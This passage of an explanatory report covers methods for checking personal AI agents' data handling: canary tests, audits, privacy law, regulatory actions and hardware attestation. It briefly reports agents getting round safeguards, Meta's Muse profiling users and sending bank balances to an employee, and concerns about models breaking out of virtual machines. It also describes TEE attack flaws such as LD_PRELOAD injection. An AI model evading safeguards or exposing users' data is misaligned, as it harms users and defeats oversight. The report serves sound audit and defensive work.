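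The prompts that Joshi extracted probably wouldn't have revealed this, because the weakness was in how Meta named web pages, not in what it told the model. Observation also leaves gaps, since the 6,800 chats show that the feature exposed data, but not why Meta chose that design or how many strangers had already read them.

### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique, harmless piece of data that a tester plants so that its later appearance elsewhere reveals a data flow. It can detect leaks from servers that the tester can't inspect. *CanaryTrap* (2020) used canaries to catch third-party apps that misused data from social network accounts. The researchers put a bait email address in an account, shared the address with an app and watched for unexpected mail sent to it. They didn't need the app developer's cooperation.

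If the tester gives each service a different address, an unexpected message also points to the service that leaked the address. Other kinds of canary work similarly, but each can raise a false alarm.

| Canary | What would reveal a leak | False alarm to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An email address used nowhere else | Mail from a stranger | A spammer guessed the address |
| A link to a page on the tester's server | A visit in the server's log | The mail provider's security scanner opened it |
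| A login for a fake website | An attempt to sign in | The agent tried it as part of a task |
| An invented fact about an invented person | A different user's agent repeats it | The model made a lucky guess |

A long random string in each canary link's address makes it very unlikely that anyone will guess it. To check whether a scanner is visiting the links, the tester can put similar ones in a second mailbox that has never had an agent. If links in both mailboxes get visits, the agent probably isn't the cause.

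For a simple canary test, a tester could send the dummy mailbox a flight confirmation from an invented airline, with a contact address that exists nowhere else, and ask the agent to add the flight to the calendar. The agent has no reason to write to that address or give it to anyone. The tester repeats this with a new confirmation and address each time, then waits for mail to arrive at any of the addresses.

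### What 300 clean trials allow

If the agent leaks the address in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss it is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/*n* is a good approximation when *n* is above about 30.

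| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

At three minutes per trial, 300 trials take 15 hours and 3,000 take 150 hours, so a single tester can rule out a common leak but will struggle to rule out a rare one. The bound also depends on three assumptions that are easy to violate.

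The upper bound in the table assumes that every leak would surface. If a company obtains a canary address but never writes to it, the tester sees nothing. When only a share *d* of leaks surface, the upper bound is roughly the figure in the table divided by *d*. With 300 clean trials and one leak in five surfacing, the true rate could be about 5%. If only one in a hundred surfaces, the test rules out almost nothing. A tester can email the canary address from an outside account to confirm that mail arrives, but can't measure how often a company that obtained the address would use it. Canaries are therefore much better at detecting an agent that emails strangers than a vendor that quietly keeps a copy of the data or trains on it.

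The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a fault affects 1% of accounts and leaks everything in them. A tester who runs 300 trials in one account has a 99% chance of picking an unaffected account and seeing no leaks. For that kind of fault, the 300 trials count as one, and the formula with *n* = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%. Running one trial in each of 300 accounts would be a much better test, but most vendors would probably object to one person opening that many.

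Finally, the product has to stay the same throughout the trials. XenoSpectrum reports that Rohan Adwankar, a user who examined his own Muse, saw an update replace the virtual machine and reattach his storage to the new one. The model servers can change with no visible sign. If an update arrives after trial 200, only the last 100 trials describe the current product, and the bound is 3%.

If a canary reveals a leak, the tester still has to work out who was responsible, because the address passed through the mail provider, the agent's vendor, the calendar and the tester's own notes. Using separate canaries for the email and the calendar entry helps narrow down the source.

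### A one-week review

One person can do the following review by working about three hours on most days. It needs a spare phone, three new mailboxes, a domain name and a simple web server. The tester should invent every person, booking and illness in the mailboxes so that a leak harms nobody. The tester should connect mailboxes A and B to separate agent accounts and leave mailbox C without an agent.

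1. **Day 1: plant the data.** Put 200 emails in each mailbox, with the same text but different canary addresses and links. Add one more email to A, about a diabetes diagnosis. Write down the vendor's promises that the review will test and what would count as breaking each one. Leave the mailboxes alone overnight and note any canary that goes off, since no agent has seen them yet.

2. **Day 2: connect the agents.** Reset the phone, install the app and film the setup screens. Grant one permission at a time while recording the traffic, and leave the phone idle for an hour after each. Compare the permissions on the account provider's own page with those the vendor lists.

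3. **Day 3: run ordinary tasks.** Give A's agent 60 tasks, each with a new flight confirmation and a new canary address, and run half of them on a schedule with nobody watching. Note every approval prompt and compare it with what the agent did.

4. **Day 4: watch from the receiving end.** Put a hotel booking form on the test server, with an optional box for a diabetic breakfast. Tell both agents not to reveal anything about health, then ask each to make ten bookings. If A's agent ticks the box eight times and B's never does, the diagnosis has affected what the hotel learns.

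5. **Day 5: read the files.** With Muse, open the memory files and the pages on contacts. With a dot, use the Activity view and ChatGPT's data export. Sort what is there into planted facts, conclusions and unexplained items. Mention a new invented friend in a chat and look for a page on them after an hour.

6. **Day 6: test forgetting.** Ask the agent to forget ten planted facts. Search for each one in the chat, the memory files, the session logs and a fresh export, and record where it remains. Then disconnect the mailbox and ask about an email that the agent has never opened.

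7. **Day 7: repeat and report.** Reconnect the mailbox and run another 60 tasks like those on day 3. A clear difference in behaviour suggests that the product changed during the week. If all 120 trials were clean and nothing changed, the upper bound is about 2.5%, for leaks that surface and for that account only.

The report should give the dates, app versions, settings and exact prompts, so someone else can repeat the work after the next update. A reviewer who finds a security flaw should tell the vendor before publishing and withhold any keys or logs, as James did. The canary addresses should stay active for at least a year, because whoever obtained one may take months to use it.

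## Privacy policies, security certificates and legal powers

An outside tester can't see what happens to an email on the vendor's servers. Auditors can examine them if the vendor allows it, and regulators and courts can sometimes require the vendor to give access. Users usually learn the results from a badge on a security page or a sentence in a privacy policy.

### What each kind of assurance covers

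| Assurance | Who sets the criteria | Who pays | What someone checks | Period | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | The vendor, within legal limits | The vendor | Nothing, unless a regulator or court investigates | Until the vendor changes it | Everyone |
| Data-processing agreement | The vendor and its customer; the law fixes minimum terms | Each side | Usually nothing, though the customer gains audit rights | The length of the contract | Both parties; vendors often publish a standard version |
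| SOC 2 Type I | The AICPA, the US accountants' body | The vendor | The design of the vendor's controls | One date | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type II | The AICPA | The vendor | Samples of records, to see whether the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO 27001 (security) | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | The vendor | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Three years, with yearly visits | The certificate is usually public; the audit report isn't |
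| ISO 42001 (AI management) | ISO and IEC | The vendor | The same, for how the company manages AI risks | Three years, with yearly visits | The certificate is usually public; the audit report isn't |
| Penetration test | The vendor and the testers | The vendor | Whichever systems the vendor puts in scope | Days or weeks | The vendor; customers may get a summary |
| Google's security assessment | The App Defense Alliance, an industry group | The app's developer | The app and the servers that handle Google data | Repeated about once a year | The developer and Google |
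| Google's Limited Use rules | Google | The developer bears the cost of compliance | The developer's stated use of the data, and complaints | As long as the app has access | The rules are public; Google's findings aren't |

A privacy policy is a set of promises, and publishing it doesn't prove that the vendor keeps them. However, a company that breaks a published promise can face legal action for deceiving its customers. Vague wording reduces that risk. For example, a vendor that writes that it "may share data with service providers" complies with its policy whether it shares one email with them or all of them.

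A data-processing agreement is a contract for organisations in which the vendor promises to use the data only as the customer instructs, to control its subcontractors, and to return or delete the data when the contract ends. OpenAI offers one to its business customers, but someone with a dot on a personal plan gets only the standard terms.

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 both certify a management system, meaning how a company finds risks, assigns responsibility for them and follows up. Under ISO 42001, for example, a company should assess the risk that its agent will leak an email and decide what to do about it. It may decide the remaining risk is acceptable. The certificate is therefore evidence that the company considered the risk, but the auditor doesn't have to test how the agent handles hostile emails.

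In a penetration test, testers attack the system, and a good test can find flaws that an auditor with a checklist would miss. But the vendor chooses what they test, and the budget limits how long they work. Few vendors publish the full findings, though an outside audit of WhatsApp's private AI system is public.

### Google's rules for apps that read Gmail

Google's requirements are unusual because Google can enforce them by cutting off the app. They apply to apps that use restricted scopes, the top tier of Google's scopes, which includes the gmail.modify scope that ChatGPT requests.

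The developer first has to explain to Google why the app needs each scope. If the app stores Gmail data on servers or sends it through them, an approved laboratory then tests the app's security, and the developer has to repeat the test about once a year. The laboratory checks, for example, how the app stores tokens and whether one user could reach another's data. Users don't see the result, but Google shows a warning before the consent screen for apps it hasn't verified, so the absence of that warning is a modest sign that the app passed.

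The Limited Use rules govern what the developer does with the data afterwards:

- The developer may use it only to provide or improve features that users can see in the app.
- The developer may not use it for advertising.
- The developer may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.
- Staff may not read it unless the user agrees to let them read specific messages, or they need to for security or legal reasons.

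Google announced these restrictions in October 2018, three months after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of companies with access to Gmail accounts had read users' emails.

These rules give some support to Meta's promise to keep Muse separate from advertising. If Meta used email from a Gmail connector to target advertisements, it would break its agreement with Google as well as its promise to users, and Google could block Muse from every Gmail account. Google competes with Meta in advertising and AI, so it has little reason to be lenient. However, Google can't inspect Meta's servers, so it would probably need a leak or a complaint to discover a violation. The rules also cover only what an app obtains through Google's interface, so they don't apply if Muse reads the same email from a phone notification or a screenshot.

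OpenAI makes an exception for quoted emails, which may enter its training data if the user hasn't turned off model improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on training. Google may treat the user's setting as permission, or it may interpret the ban more narrowly than its wording suggests.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 is the report business customers most often request from a software vendor. The vendor describes its own system and controls, and an accounting firm examines them. Suppose the vendor requires managers to cancel an employee's access within 24 hours of the employee leaving. In a Type I examination, the auditor judges whether the rule is suitable and in place on a given date. In a Type II examination, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the year and compares their leaving dates with the dates they lost access.

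A Type II report is often over 100 pages long, but a reader checking a personal agent can start with six things.

1. **The opinion.** This comes near the front and gives the auditor's name and the dates covered. An "unqualified" opinion is the good one. "Qualified" means that the auditor found a significant problem in at least one area, and "adverse" means that the problems were widespread.

2. **The system boundary.** The system description lists the products and infrastructure under examination. The reader should search it for the exact name of the agent, because the company's name on the cover doesn't mean that the report covers everything the company sells.

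3. **The categories.** Security is compulsory. Availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a report can be spotless and contain nothing on whether the vendor uses personal data as promised.

4. **The subservice organisations.** These are outside companies that the system depends on, such as a cloud host. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names them but excludes their controls. If the agent's virtual machines run at a carved-out host, the reader needs the host's own SOC 2 report as well.

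5. **The exceptions.** A long table lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. An entry such as "for 2 of 25 employees, access remained active after 24 hours" is an exception. The auditor can still give an unqualified opinion if other controls made up for it.

6. **The customer's duties.** The vendor lists controls that it expects customers to operate. If the list includes reviewing which apps an agent can reach, and the customer has never done this, the auditor's conclusion doesn't fully apply to that customer.

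A result of "no exceptions" is weaker evidence when the sample is small. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 28% chance of passing a test of 25 cases.

A report can pass all of these checks and still not cover the agent a user is about to connect, as OpenAI's certificates show.

| Certificate | What OpenAI lists as covered | Personal plans |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The API and ChatGPT's business products | Not listed |
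| ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (privacy) | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Not listed |
| ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Included |
| PCI DSS (card payments) | The parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments | Possibly, for payments only |
| CSA STAR Level 1 | The API and ChatGPT's business products | Not listed |

Dots launched on personal plans, so the only certificate that clearly covers them is the one for AI management. OpenAI names Enterprise and Edu in its ISO 27001 entry but not Business, so a small company that pays for ChatGPT Business also has reason to check whether that certificate covers its plan. For the last entry in the table, OpenAI says the Cloud Security Alliance has "evaluated" its services, but the badge on the same page describes it as a self-assessment.

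The period a SOC 2 report covers can also exclude an agent. If a report for the year to 30 September 2026 included dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, the auditor would have had only two days of records to sample. A vendor can cover the months since its last report with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the vendor writes this letter and no auditor checks it.

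The AICPA plans to update the criteria, and the accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover AI. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, is designed for agents. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios and test its behaviour at least every quarter. This is more relevant to the owner of a personal agent than a yearly check of staff records. However, the company behind AIUC-1 accredits the auditors itself, whereas independent bodies accredit the firms that issue most ISO certificates.

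### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that Delve, a start-up that helps companies get SOC 2 reports, produced false evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that then signed them without real testing (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver also alleged that Delve told clients they had met every requirement when it had skipped major ones.

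The evidence was a set of leaked reports. There were 494, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, and 493 of them were nearly identical and shared a typing error. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the author also alleged that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response was missing.

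Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. Delve told customers that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. WeMoral, whose account is hostile to Delve, adds that the chief executive called the source a hacker, that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company, and that a class action followed.

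Templates plausibly explain some of the similarity, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording and small software companies with the same cloud host have similar controls. Templates don't explain a conclusion written before the end of the audit period, because an auditor can't know in June whether a control will work in August. If the dates in the leaked files are genuine, these early conclusions are the most damaging evidence. Delve is correct that auditors sign the reports, but this doesn't answer the charge that Delve wrote them. None of this proves the allegations, and no Delve employee has made them publicly under their own name.

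Nothing suggests that Meta or OpenAI used Delve. The case matters here because the customers who received these reports couldn't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a small compliance site, points out that the company buying a report often isn't the one that suffers if it is wrong. A real examination is also hard to do for $6,000, the price the site says Delve dropped to from $15,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test included.

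A customer can do limited checks on an auditor. US states license accounting firms and publish the register, and the AICPA has a searchable file of many firms' peer reviews, in which another accounting firm inspects their work. A customer with two reports from the same auditor can also compare the test results, which should differ even if the introductions are the same.

### Rights under the GDPR

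The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has kept its own version. Both put most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. When a company gives its staff an agent, the company is usually the controller and the vendor its processor. When someone signs up as an individual, the vendor is normally the controller for what it does with the data.

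An access request is the most useful legal tool for checking a vendor's claims. Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their data and to be told what it is used for, where it came from and how long the controller plans to keep it. The controller has one month to answer, or three for a complex request, and normally can't charge a fee.

Two rulings by the EU's highest court in 2023 strengthened this right. In a case against the Austrian postal service, the court held that a person who asks who received their data is entitled to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "service providers", unless the controller can't identify them or the request is excessive. A user could therefore ask which companies handled their flight confirmation, which a public list of subprocessors doesn't show. In a case about a Finnish bank, the court held that a customer could learn when and why staff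 had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had done it. Muse's own audit trail probably leaves out this kind of staff access.

The right to erasure requires a controller to delete data it no longer needs or has no legal basis to keep. The controller must also tell the companies that received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The right has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. It is unclear how the right applies to a trained model. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them remains an open problem.

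These rights also belong to people who never signed up. A friend who writes to a Muse user could ask Meta for the contents of Muse's page about that friend. Meta could object that the page is in someone else's private files, and the law lets a controller withhold material to protect other people. To answer the request, Meta would have to search machines that its own policies forbid it to look inside, so such requests could become difficult test cases.

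An answer to an access request is still the vendor's own account, as a help page is, but the vendor has a legal duty to answer fully, and a regulator can check the answer against the vendor's systems. EU regulators can demand documents, enter premises, and order a company to stop using data. The ICO has similar powers, including notices that compel a company to undergo an audit.

### California and the law on deception

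The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights depend on the state where they live. California's privacy rights are among the strongest. Residents can opt out of the sale of their personal data, and can ask a large company to disclose, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The company has 45 days to answer such a request and can take another 45.

California law treats the contents of email and text messages as sensitive information unless the company holding them was the intended recipient. Meta isn't the intended recipient of an airline's confirmation email, so a Muse user can tell Meta to use that email only for purposes such as providing the service. But California's right to deletion covers only data that a company collected from the person making the request. Someone whose emails reached Meta through a friend's mailbox could ask to see what Meta has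 on them, but probably couldn't use this right to have it deleted.

New state rules will require yearly cybersecurity audits at companies whose use of personal data poses a significant security risk. The largest companies have until April 2028 to finish their first. A company certifies to the state that it did the audit but doesn't routinely hand over the report, so the public may learn little from it. Users can't sue over most violations, except after certain data breaches.

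The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act anywhere in the United States against a company that makes a false statement likely to mislead consumers, even if no privacy law required the company to say anything. Its case against Zoom is the closest precedent for a case over a company's claims about its agent. According to the FTC, Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while holding keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom said it never meant to deceive anyone, but acknowledged that it had not used the term in its usual sense. It settled in November 2020 without admitting the allegations or paying a fine, and agreed to outside security assessments every two years.

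If Meta advertises that only users hold the key to Muse's Confidential VM and the claim is false, the FTC could bring a similar case. It could do much less about a claim such as "we take your privacy seriously", which is too vague to be clearly disproved.

### What regulators have done about personal agents

The ICO has paid the most visible attention to agents, publishing an early report on them on 8 January 2026. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said at the time that the public "needs assurances" about their information before trusting agents to book flights or help with household finances (ICO (2026)). The report describes how the ICO thinks existing law applies. Inside Privacy notes that it is explicitly not guidance, although TechRound (2026) called it draft guidance.

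ICO staff wrote in their report that organisations "remain responsible" for how they use personal information, however independent the software appears. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) lists their duties, including security, accuracy, and data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. Minimisation is hard to reconcile with Gmail's permissions, which give an agent that needs one message access to all 40,000. A vendor would have to argue that its software fetches only what the task requires.

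On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton says these changes include clearer explanations of training and better ways for people to use their rights, and that the ICO will check that the companies keep their promises. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

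The ICO then asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. A statutory code carries more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account where it is relevant. The ICO's 30 questions are unusually specific, covering session isolation, identifiers for agents and tamper-evident logs (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

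A tamper-evident log can make it harder for a vendor to rewrite history. One common design gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

fingerprint(*n*) = SHA256(fingerprint(*n* − 1) + entry(*n*))

If someone later edits a log entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The vendor could hide the edit by recalculating the whole chain of fingerprints, so a regulator or another outsider needs to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. The method also can't detect an action that the software never logged.

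Muse reached the UK on 24 November. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said that the regulator had made Meta's duties clear to it before launch, especially the duty to ensure that users and the wider public can "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. The mention of the wider public may matter for people who don't use Muse but write to people who do. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, though the statement isn't an approval of Muse. The ICO could learn things through the scheme that users can't, but it hasn't said what Meta will report or whether it will publish any of that information.

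The consumer and financial regulators issued their own statements the same day, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). The regulators' joint forum had written to ministers about personal agents eight days earlier.

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation by several US states into Meta's AI agent Muse. *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (MadRobot, 2026) attributes the investigation to reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. Knudsen has sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a legal order for documents or answers. Meta has 30 days to respond, according to *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (96.7 KISS FM, 2026).

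This demand could help establish whether the two bank balances that Muse sent to a Meta employee were real. Unlike outsiders, investigators can press Meta to search its records for the balances and can then ask the banks about them. They might not publish what they find unless they sue or reach a settlement.

Muse launched in the EU on 7 December, three months after its US release. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes separate settings for which accounts Muse can read and whether Meta can use conversations to improve its models. Users approve emails and purchases separately. These controls make consent clearer but, like ChatGPT's training switch, don't prove that the company follows users' choices.

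No regulator seems to have announced an action specifically against dots. This may be because dots are new or because Muse has drawn more complaints, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI handles data better.

### The White House accord's auditors

Meta and OpenAI are also due to get outside auditors under a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish.

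These audits aren't designed to cover how the companies handle users' data. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditors are to assess controls on what models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Their assessment includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. An auditor might therefore examine whether Muse could break out of its virtual machine, but none of the accord's four commitments requires anyone to check how long Meta keeps an email, who reads it or whether it enters a training set.

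The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it has no rules on independence or conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor with a similar interest, makes a similar case for rules. Both are still right that a company could choose a friendly auditor and a narrow scope. The Delve allegations concern a field that already has the standards the accord lacks.

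### Do penalties make promises credible?

There is a good argument that users can trust a large vendor's specific promises even when they can't check them. Under the GDPR, the fine for a serious violation can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $8 billion on its 2025 figures. Secretly breaking a promise about advertising would probably involve dozens of engineers and lawyers, any of whom could go to a reporter. The leaks about Muse's human callers and OpenAI's chat reviewers suggest that such secrets soon become public.

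Enforcement, however, can take years. In June 2013 the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to Ireland's regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over such transfers in May 2023, almost ten years later, and Meta appealed.

Facebook's history with the FTC gives more reason to doubt audits. From 2012, an FTC order required the company to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme's controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users, but the public didn't learn the scale until 2018. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty, equal to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

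Delay and the chance of escaping detection both reduce a penalty's force. If a company expects a fine *F* with probability *q* after *t* years, and discounts future money at a rate *r*, the fine is worth this much today:

*qF* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A $5 billion fine with a 10% chance of happening in five years, discounted at 8%, has an expected cost today of about $340 million. That would deter a small shortcut, but perhaps not a practice worth billions. The calculation leaves out lost customers and private lawsuits. Chen reports that Meta had settled a privacy case for $18 billion a few weeks before it launched Muse. If that figure from a small news site is right, a settlement can cost far more than the FTC's fine did, but Meta still asked for access to people's email soon afterwards.

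Regulators have stopped products much faster than they have punished companies. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. The ICO's talks with Meta before the UK launch may have had a similar effect, but neither has published what changed as a result.

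Penalties probably work best when a promise is specific and insiders would notice the company breaking it, as with a ban on using Gmail data for advertising. They do little when the promise is vague or the breach leaves no trace, such as one engineer reading one mailbox. Users can make enforcement slightly easier by saving a dated copy of the privacy policy and screenshots of their settings on the day they connect an account, because the vendor can change both before anyone investigates.

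## Hardware attestation: proving which software handles the data

With hardware attestation, a user's phone can check which software a server is running before it sends the user's email there, and send nothing if the check fails. Fines and audits come only after a vendor has had the email.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, can read everything in their memory. In the TEEs that AI services use, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that no software on the machine can read, so the hypervisor sees only encrypted data. It can still see which parts of the memory a program uses and when. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer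 AMD and Intel processors can protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM, so companies can move existing software into one with few changes.

### How a phone checks a server

Designs differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. **The server measures its software.** As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running total called the measurement:

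   measurement(*n*) = SHA384(measurement(*n* − 1) + SHA384(component *n*))

Cohere measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, the configuration, the application and the state of the graphics processor (GPU). Changing one byte of any component changes the final value.

2. **The software in the TEE creates a pair of keys.** Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the TEE.

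3. **The phone sends a random number**, called a nonce, which it has never used before.

4. **The chip signs a report.** The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and a fingerprint of the public key. The signing key belongs to that particular chip, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate for it.

5. **The phone checks the report.** The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement must be on a list of approved software. The firmware's patch level must be recent enough, since older versions may have known flaws. The nonce must be the one the phone just sent, which rules out an old report.

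6. **The phone encrypts the data with the public key from the report** and sends it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The last step can release a key instead of a message. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes this for AI companies that run their models on other people's machines. The model stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation, and a separate service then sends the key into the confidential VM. A personal agent's memory could be protected the same way, with the user's phone holding the key.

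Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's protection. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode and sign their own reports, which the confidential VM can check and pass on. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes the alternative of extending the processor's TEE to an attached ordinary AI chip.

### What a matching hash leaves open

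A measurement is 96 hexadecimal digits long, and nobody can tell from it what the program does. If the vendor alone decides which measurements are acceptable, it could approve a program that copies every message, and the phone's checks would all still pass. Two additions make such a program harder to hide.

One safeguard is a public log of approved software, which another company can host. The vendor can only add entries to it, and the phone accepts a server only if the measurement of its software is in the log. To spy on one person with a special version, a vendor would have to publish that version's measurement, and outsiders might notice that it matches no known release. The log can't prevent the spying, but the vendor can't quietly remove the evidence.

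The other is a reproducible build. A reviewer reads the source code, compiles it and gets a file identical to the vendor's, and therefore the same measurement. This can be difficult because compilers often insert dates or file paths that differ between machines. Gloria Z writes that full reproducibility is not the norm. Some developers instead have a service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign a statement of which source code it used, so a reviewer must also trust GitHub.

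Meta would also write the Muse app that performs the checks, so its own app would be checking its own server. Researchers can take a phone app apart to see whether it refuses a bad report, and app stores generally give everyone the same version. Muse also has a website, where checks deserve less confidence because a browser loads the site's code again on each visit and Meta could send different code to one user.

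### Apple, Meta and Google compared

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. Meta followed with Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google with Private AI Compute that November. The table is based on public accounts from late 2025 to mid-2026.

| System | What outsiders can inspect | What the user's device enforces | What stays closed |
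|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software, source code for some security components, a test environment and a public log | Sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log | Much of the source code and the chip design; builds aren't fully reproducible |
| Meta Private Processing | A technical paper, audit reports and a log hosted by Cloudflare | Checks the measurement, patch level and freshness of the report | Some of the software behind the log entries; builds aren't fully reproducible |
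| Google Private AI Compute | A technical description and a summary of an outside audit | Checks the server's report before opening an encrypted session | Source code and many details of how Google protects its own AI chips |
| OpenAI | No comparable system in use, apparently | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | The 2025 design paper; no comparable system in use, apparently | Not applicable | Not applicable |

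Apple lets outsiders examine the most, since they can run its server software themselves. But it also makes the phone, the operating system and the server chip, so a user who distrusts Apple has no independent party to rely on. Meta uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware, which spreads trust across more companies.

In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a May 2026 essay on a private chatbot that uses the same technology, reports that Meta had only partly delivered the promised access. The essay, which is otherwise favourable to Meta, also lists two hardware gaps that Meta acknowledges: neither the links between GPUs nor the GPUs' own memory is encrypted.

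OpenAI is studying these methods, but Tetali calls them "an open area of exploration". Anthropic and Pattern Labs set out principles for a system without announcing a product.

### The audit of WhatsApp's system

The best public evidence on how such systems fail comes from Trail of Bits, a security company that audited Meta's design before launch and summarised the results in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor or informational, unfixed and gave its reasons in an appendix to the audit report.

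One serious flaw was that the server loaded some of its configuration after taking the measurement. This configuration included environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server. The measurement would not have changed, because the server took it before reading the setting, so every phone would still have accepted the server. Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

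Another flaw let an attacker reuse old reports, because they contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. Someone who broke into a single TEE could have saved its report and connection keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. Phones would have accepted the old report and sent their messages to the attacker, so one break-in could have exposed users indefinitely instead of for one session. Meta fixed this by putting a random value from each new connection into the report, so a saved copy doesn't match later connections.

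The patch-level check was flawed too, because WhatsApp accepted the firmware's own report of its version number, which compromised firmware could falsify. WhatsApp now checks the number against a certificate signed by AMD. The auditors also found that the host could describe nonexistent hardware devices to the confidential VM, which would then give those devices access to protected memory.

Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws were in how Meta built the system rather than in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It found the flaws because Meta gave it access before launch. An outside user who checked only that the phone accepted the server's report would have missed all four. The lack of reproducible builds was harder to fix. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

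### Attacks by people who can touch the server

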